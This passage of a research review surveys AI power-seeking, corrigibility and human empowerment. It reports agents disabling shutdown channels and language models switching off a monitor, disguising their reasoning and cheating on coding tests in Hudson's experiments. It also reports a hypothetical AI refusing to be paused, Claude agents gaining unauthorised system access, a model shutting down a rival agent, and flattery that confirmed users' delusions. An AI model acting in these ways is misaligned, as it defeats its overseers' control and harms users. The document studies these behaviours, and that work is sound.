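| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

Using one arbitrary goal therefore prevented between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the damage. But the results varied with the settings. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same version of AUP caused just over half of the ordinary agent's side effects and earned 98% of its reward. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of different levels in training, though AUP still did better than the ordinary agent. When the penalty was large enough, the agent stopped moving.

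An agent with a cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, did less damage than the AUP agent in two of the tasks where little moved by itself, but it earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, it wandered about and usually earned none.

### When the AI keeps its options and a person loses hers

Neither set of experiments included a human with goals. The pedestrian in the gridworld was an object that disappeared on contact, and AUP protected it, as it did the crate, because removing it changed how well the *agent* could achieve random goals. AUP therefore protects people only to the extent that their losses affect the agent's own AU.

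We can easily construct a case where they don't. A robot and a worker share a warehouse with a locked storeroom, and both know the code. The robot's auxiliary goals are to have a certain crate in the storeroom, to have it in the yard, and to have the worker in the storeroom, with AUs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The robot then changes the code and tells nobody. It can still move the crate to either place and let the worker in, so its three AUs stay the same and it receives no penalty. But the worker can now enter only if the robot opens the door. If the robot never does, the worker's AU falls to zero for every goal that needs the storeroom.

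The penalty can also discourage the robot from helping. If the robot had the only key and gave it to the worker, her AU would rise, but the robot would incur the penalty because its own AU would fall.

Yang and colleagues make a similar criticism of AUP and relative reachability. A situation may remain possible even though a person's own actions no longer help bring it about, and a measure that ignores her actions will not reflect this. The warehouse robot has gained little by AUP's measure, so limiting an AI's gains in power is not enough to prevent human losses. In the constant-sum game of matching pennies, the AI could also lower human POWER without raising its own.

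Turner made modest claims for the method. He says in the introduction to the thesis that it offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

### AUP as one objective among five

AUP survives in more recent work as one part of a larger design. In Nayebi's ranking of five scores, the fourth, for avoiding irreversible effects, is a version of it. This impact score is minus

(1/k) Σ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|,

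where b is what the AI believes about the state of the world before it acts, b′ is what it expects to believe afterwards, and u₁ to u_k are auxiliary functions that score states from 0 to 1. Using beliefs lets the penalty work when the AI can't see everything.

The formula also changes what AUP measures. Turner's version compares how well the agent could still achieve each goal, while Nayebi's compares how well the state itself scores. Nayebi's version therefore penalizes an action that closes off future options only if the designers include a function that records those options. Nayebi includes one for an important option, whether a human request to shut down would still work, and ranks its score second. This addresses part of what AUP lacked, because the off-switch is an option that belongs to a person. To protect the warehouse worker in the same way, the designers would need a function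 for whether she can open the storeroom.

The ranking comes from weights. Suppose the task can change the AI's total by at most 2 before weighting, and the designers never want the task to outweigh a side effect of size 0.1. The impact score's weight must then be more than 20 times the task's. With weights like these, the best policy in the one-round version of Nayebi's model is always to ask for approval before acting.

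In the version with many rounds, a "control meter" runs from 0, where humans have full control, to 1, where they have none. The designers decide how much each type of action moves it. If the AI never acts without approval, lies or does anything irreversible, the probability that the meter ever passes a level x within T rounds is at most

exp(−x²/2T).

This guarantee is weak because, for x = 0.5 and ten rounds, it only limits the chance of losing more than half of human control to at most about 99%. Nayebi's paper consists of theorems and reports no experiments, though it suggests how developers might compute each score for a language model.

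### Empowerment as an objective

Other researchers have tried to increase human power directly. Most of them use empowerment, the measure of influence in Yang and colleagues' theorem about assistants and bystanders. In its original form it is a channel capacity, the largest amount of information that a channel can carry:

empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where I is the mutual information between A, the person's action or sequence of actions, and S′, the situation some steps later. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions.

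Many recent papers, including Yang and colleagues', leave out the maximum and measure the information in the actions a person actually takes, which they call effective empowerment. Someone who could take any of four exits but uses the same one every day out of habit has 2 bits of empowerment by the original definition and none by the newer one. Pol, the plan a person would actually follow, differs from what she could do in the same way. But a person who knows which exit she needs and walks straight to it is just as predictable, so her effective empowerment is also zero, even though her AU may be as high as possible.

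Empowerment is attractive as a goal for an assistant because the assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants. Yuqing Du and colleagues used it in *AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment". In one illustration, a robot works out that a person would have more empowerment with two of the doors around her open. Calculating empowerment exactly takes a lot of computing, so the researchers trained their assistants on an approximation that takes less. As far as they knew, theirs was the first method to use the idea successfully with real people. The method didn't outperform an assistant that already knew the person's goal.

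A constructed example shows when an assistant does better by not guessing a person's goal. A person wants to use one of four locked rooms, and her assistant doesn't know which. It has time to unlock two rooms, or to unlock one and clear out the furniture. The right room is worth 1 to her if it is clear and 0.6 if it is cluttered. An assistant that maximises the number of places she can go unlocks two rooms, which gives her 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on average. An assistant that guesses which room she wants, then unlocks and clears it, gives her q on average, where q is the probability that the guess is right. Guessing is better if the assistant is right more than 30% of the time. Du and colleagues recommend empowerment when goals are hard to infer, and they warn that inference can fail when the assistant's model of the person is wrong.

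*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The researchers fine-tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 4,138 examples from a collection of competitive programming solutions, and tested them with another language model playing the human programmer. The three assistants trained for empowerment beat every alternative on two measures of success. One was the share of problems solved at the first attempt, which was between 17% and 18% for these assistants.

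This is evidence that an objective with no explicit goal can help someone reach a particular goal. It doesn't show that the objective would help the programmer with whatever goal she had, because every test had the same one, a working solution to a set problem. A broader test would give the same assistant to programmers who wanted different things from the same code, such as speed, readability or a chance to learn.

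### Whose power?

In Yang and colleagues' gridworlds, assistants that maximised one user's empowerment often reduced a bystander's. An AI can therefore increase one person's power, as its designers defined it, while reducing another's.

Some of the harm came from the empowerment objective itself. The assistant that ended up standing on the bystander's goal did this when it maximised the user's empowerment, but not when it inferred the user's goal, probably because inferring the goal gave it a more useful place to go. In another layout, in only some training runs, an assistant moved boxes from the sides of the grid to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came towards it.

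The choice between the two objectives made a large difference for assistants that could move boxes from anywhere, but no statistically significant difference for those that had to stand next to a box to move it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more capable assistant is better at exploiting what the environment offers, so its objective matters more.

To protect the bystander, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment and tested it in 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. That rate is far higher than in the main experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in about half of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the others. Where it rose, it ended only about 2% above its level with an assistant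 that acted at random.

Protecting the bystander's influence significantly reduced the user's reward, which counts the goals the user reaches. Weighting the two people's empowerment equally was an arbitrary choice, and the researchers know of no correct answer to whose empowerment should come first. Their method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

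How an objective combines people's power can matter as much as how it measures that power. Suppose an AI can leave two people with 1 and 9 units of power, or with 4 each. An AI that maximises the sum chooses the unequal outcome (10 against 8), while one that maximises the product chooses the equal outcome (16 against 9). Heitzig and Potham criticise earlier work on empowerment for having no way to combine the power of several people, and for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they reach their goals. Their objective combines power across a population and over time according to explicit principles of fairness. Because it covers any condition a person might want to bring about, it is closer to an AU landscape than to a count of distinguishable outcomes.

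Heitzig and Potham examined how such an AI would behave in an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They worked through simple situations on paper and trained an agent in a gridworld. They expect such an AI to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible. But they think it might also sometimes manipulate people's beliefs, move power from one person to another, or refuse to be paused.

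The AI refuses because it maximises the sum of everyone's power. For example, if an AI runs the water supply for ten people and one of them asks it to pause, pausing might give her 4 more units of power but take 1 unit from each of the other nine. Total human power would fall by 5, so the AI keeps running. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this is a fault, because the AI behaves this way only when doing so increases human power overall.

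That defence depends on the AI's estimates being right. The objective relies on a model of how people behave, and Heitzig and Potham warn that flawed training could make that model convenient but inaccurate. If an AI wrongly believes that people are better off when it keeps running, its objective gives it a reason to refuse the pause that would let them fix the mistake. Heitzig and Potham say that tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments are still badly needed.

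### Accepting correction without measuring power

Hudson's corrigibility transformation avoids the question of whose power to count, because it doesn't measure anybody's. It replaces almost any goal G with one that gives the agent no reason to resist updates. Every action a comes in two versions: a₀ refuses any update that arrives through the designated channel during the action, and a₁ accepts it. The new reward is

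R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q_G(s, a₀) if i = 0.

Q_G(s, a₀) is the total reward the agent predicts under the old goal if it refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus for accepting them.

Hudson tested the method in a gridworld where the route to a target crosses two tiles, each with a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown signal. Only one of the tiles is the designated channel. A button can disable each of them. The table gives the results from 64 training runs with both tiles active at the start.

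| Agent | Accepted a designated shutdown | Disabled the designated channel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse a shutdown | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

Signals arrive only 90% of the time, so 89% is almost every time one arrives. Simply forbidding disobedience doesn't work, because most of the agents that couldn't refuse learned to disable the channel before anyone could use it.

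In a second gridworld, agents gathered ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of these updates. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. In the richest environment, they picked 0.33 pieces per run, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents. Transformed agents gathered fruit without regard to supervision and accepted between 95% and 98% of the updates. Giving agents a large reward for being updated worked about as well where fruit was plentiful, but where it was scarce they accepted only 74% of the updates.

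Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating on the tests. The prompt told the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and have them shut down if it noticed the cheating. When they could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none. They still cheated in 92% of cases, as the original goal required.

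The prompt for the transformed goal told the models to act as if they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The result therefore mainly shows that the models followed an explicit instruction. Hudson expects using the transformation in training to have a more robust effect, but hasn't yet tested this on language models.

### Does accepting updates limit resource gathering?

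For the most part it doesn't. Hudson proves that the transformed goal favours the same underlying actions as the old one would if the agent could refuse updates without losing anything. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI can do a task worth 7 with modest resources or 10 with a large hoard. There is an even chance that its designers will shut it down first, unless it gives up 1 to guard its off-switch.

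| Plan | Value under the original goal, if it can't refuse shutdown | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Modest resources | 3.5 | 7 + δ |
| Hoard | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Hoard and guard the off-switch | 9 | 9 + δ |

The original AI hoards and guards. The transformed AI stops guarding but still hoards, because the bonus is the same for every plan and hoarding still beats modesty by 3. The transformation removes only the power-seeking that serves to prevent updates. Hudson even counts it as an advantage that the agent can use the resources it would have put into resisting for its other aims.

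Whether people lose AU then depends on when they step in, as with the obedient hoarder that changes its policy on request. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone asks it to stop, and that it may accidentally block shutdown while doing something else. To reduce both risks, Hudson suggests further work on incentives for cautious action, such as AUP.

The transformation also protects only one channel. In the gridworld with two shutdown tiles, Hudson wanted the agent to disable the undesignated tile and continue. This is sensible if the other signal comes from a vandal, but a neighbour whose land the AI is using would be equally unable to stop it. Hudson notes that whoever controls the designated channel could redirect an AI from a goal that benefits society to private interests, and calls for rules on who may send updates and which updates they may make.

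## Evidence from language models and their users

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured what resources and options a language model tries to gain, whether it accepts correction, and what happens to the people who use it. A result about one of these does not establish the others, though people often quote it as if it did. For example, a model can break into a computer without much lowering anyone's attainable utility (AU), and a person can lose a great deal by using a chatbot that gains nothing.

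### Instrumental goals in test answers

If power is useful for most goals, training a model harder to succeed might make it favour gaining power more. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers also release copies saved during training. They gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The tasks fall into six groups, which test whether the model reasons about evading shutdown, hacking, running extra copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. None of the groups is specifically about gathering money or computing power. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.5 or more as instrumental.

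| Stage of training | Instrumental answers, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After learning to imitate example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers is better | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate had already risen before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly chance, since the rate was 34% at step 175 and 38% at step 275. The fall by the end of training is better supported, because between the first stage and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on only three. In a larger version of the model, tested only at the beginning and end, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

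The size of the fall is less certain. The small model's average score dropped only from 0.30 to 0.22, so counting answers above a threshold makes the change look bigger. Labels from a second judge model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched GPT-4o's 69% of the time on average and 55% of the time at step 200. The researchers also capped answers at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If the later copies produced longer reasoning, as models often do after this kind of training, the cap may have cut off some answers before they reached a plan.

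Reinforcement learning here rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Power doesn't help solve maths problems, so this training did little to encourage power-seeking. Alparslan and colleagues likewise suggest that such training may create less pressure towards power-seeking than broader kinds of reinforcement learning. Their result is evidence against the idea that all optimisation makes a model seek power, but it is much weaker evidence about training on long tasks where money or access would help. The benchmark also measures only what a model writes about gaining options, and no human in it can lose anything.

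### Agents that gained access or removed a rival

Some evidence about what models do comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the outside partner that built the tests had mistakenly connected them to the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, one early model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings.

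Here a model did increase its options, and it also reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. This is reassuring about their motives, but link 1, the claim that many AIs would seek power, requires only that more access is useful for the assigned task. In these tests the task was to break into computers, so the incidents are weak evidence of what a model would do during an ordinary task such as booking a holiday.

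Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but only 9.2 million of them showed possible signs of internet access. The company's first search is a better guide to the rate. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three of the four cases.

The Japanese trade press article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, published by ITmedia, describes a test in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good ratings. Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced released model at the time, shut down a rival agent. Ogre had the same kind of reason to dethrone Giant. However, the loser in the test was another AI, and the researchers had designed the test to bring out extreme behaviour.

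IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2026 stock-market filing that AI systems, including its own models, have sometimes tried to interfere with the mechanisms used to evaluate or oversee models.

### Low risk because of limited capability

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report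 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers did a fairly light review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. They assessed the chance of a catastrophe, not a model's options, whether it accepts correction, or what humans can achieve.

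The reason for the low rating matters because Christian Tarsney's proofs imply that near-total control attracts almost any agent that has a good chance of getting it. A model with no such chance doesn't test that prediction, however well it behaves. Its good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise evaluations more often than researchers realise.

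The limited capability of AI may not reassure us for long. In November METR published an 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

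METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By October, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, which the August report didn't assess.

### What happened to people who talked to Claude

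*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of users, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

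| What is distorted | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude for moral judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm in conversations with moderate potential, so the last column isn't a subset of the one before it. They regard the figures for actual harm as lower bounds, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to mention it. The rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

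About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk through flattery, by confirming what they already thought, including that a conspiracy was persecuting them. In other conversations, Claude wrote a series of romantic messages, with emojis and advice on when to send them. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and felt the words weren't their own.

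Sharma and colleagues point out that their concept "concerns outcomes, not capacities". A prisoner who sees her situation clearly and acts on her own values is situationally empowered, although her AU is low for most goals. But the two concepts overlap because AU depends on pol, the plan a person would actually follow. Someone who starts to believe a conspiracy theory has as many options as before, but she will choose worse plans for any goal that depends on the facts. The study can detect some of these losses in AU, but only for the goals the users had.

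The study can't show whether Claude's users lost AU overall. Its scale has no positive end, so a tenant whom Claude helped negotiate a lower rent would be rated "none", the same as a tenant Claude didn't help. The study also has no comparison with what the same people would have believed or done without Claude.

The study offers no support for link 2, the claim that an AI's gain is a human loss, because it records no gain for Claude. Flattery can hurt a user without giving the AI more power.

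The results on user approval are more worrying for link 4, which relies on people to correct an AI. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Carey and Everitt's proof requires a human who asks the AI to stop whenever continuing is worse for her, but these users seem to have been pleased when they had reason to object. Training models on such approval could make the problem worse. The share of these conversations in user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

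### Losing influence when no AI seeks power

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI tries to take it. Douglas and another of the authors, David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude's users. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
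2. Companies, governments and other institutions therefore replace people with AI.
3. As the economy, culture and the state come to depend less on people, people lose the means of steering them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Whoever has economic power can shape culture and politics, for example, and changes in culture affect how people vote and spend.
5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

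*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* explains that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. That constraint disappears if AI does the work.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen even if every AI is perfectly corrigible. Each of a town's 100 business owners can replace her staff with an AI that obeys her. Doing so earns her an extra 3 a year, but the lost wages reduce spending in the town and cost every owner, including her, 0.1. She gains 2.9 by automating, whatever the others do. Once all 100 have automated, each has gained 3 but lost 10, and the former staff have lost their wages. Any owner can switch off her AI, but that would cost her another 2.9. The outcome depends on the assumed figures. If each automation instead made goods cheaper and benefited every owner by 0.1, each would end up 13 ahead.

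The catastrophic convergence conjecture (CCC) concerns a single capable AI, so it doesn't cover this kind of loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the CCC could still be true, but it would describe only some of the ways humans might lose AU, and preventing power-seeking wouldn't prevent the others.

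*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that these routes still depend on misaligned AI, and treats them as much less worrying than power-seeking. Whether the routes require misalignment depends on whose goals an AI must serve to count as aligned. In the example, every AI is aligned with its owner, but none is aligned with the town.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that the scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss but none that slows it, and show a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this is unrealistic because people respond to what they believe is coming. If customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of AI could produce political movements, bans or conflict long before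 AI has replaced most workers. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" and expects the future to branch, or even reverse, at such points.

After AI agents caused several hacking incidents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced models. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

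This supports Jedlička's claim that people won't remain passive, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. If the third step of the argument is right, opposition becomes less effective as institutions need people less, because a strike by workers nobody needs achieves little. The dispute is therefore largely about whether people will act while they still have influence. Jedlička doesn't claim that the result would be peaceful, and a violent conflict over AI could itself destroy much of what people can achieve.

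*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control. This is a reasonable challenge to the phrase "loss of control", but less of a problem for a claim about AU, which can fall from any starting level. For example, a farmer who has never controlled the weather or the price of wheat still loses AU if she can no longer sell her crop.

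### What it would take to measure human attainable utility

None of these studies measures human AU over a range of goals and compares it with what it would be without the AI, and no other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. Even the experiment with coding assistants trained to empower users gave every simulated programmer the same goal.

Researchers could first ask several hundred people what they would like to achieve in the next year. They could then assign each participant a random goal from the pooled list and pay for success, which would reveal the plans people really follow for goals they didn't choose. Half the participants would have access to the AI. The researchers would need to report the results for each goal separately, because an average can hide losses on some goals. They could also withdraw the AI from some users at the end to see whether they could still manage without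 it.

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would miss most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a person without a chatbot still has to find work in an economy that uses AI. To study these effects, researchers would have to compare whole companies or towns and follow them for years.
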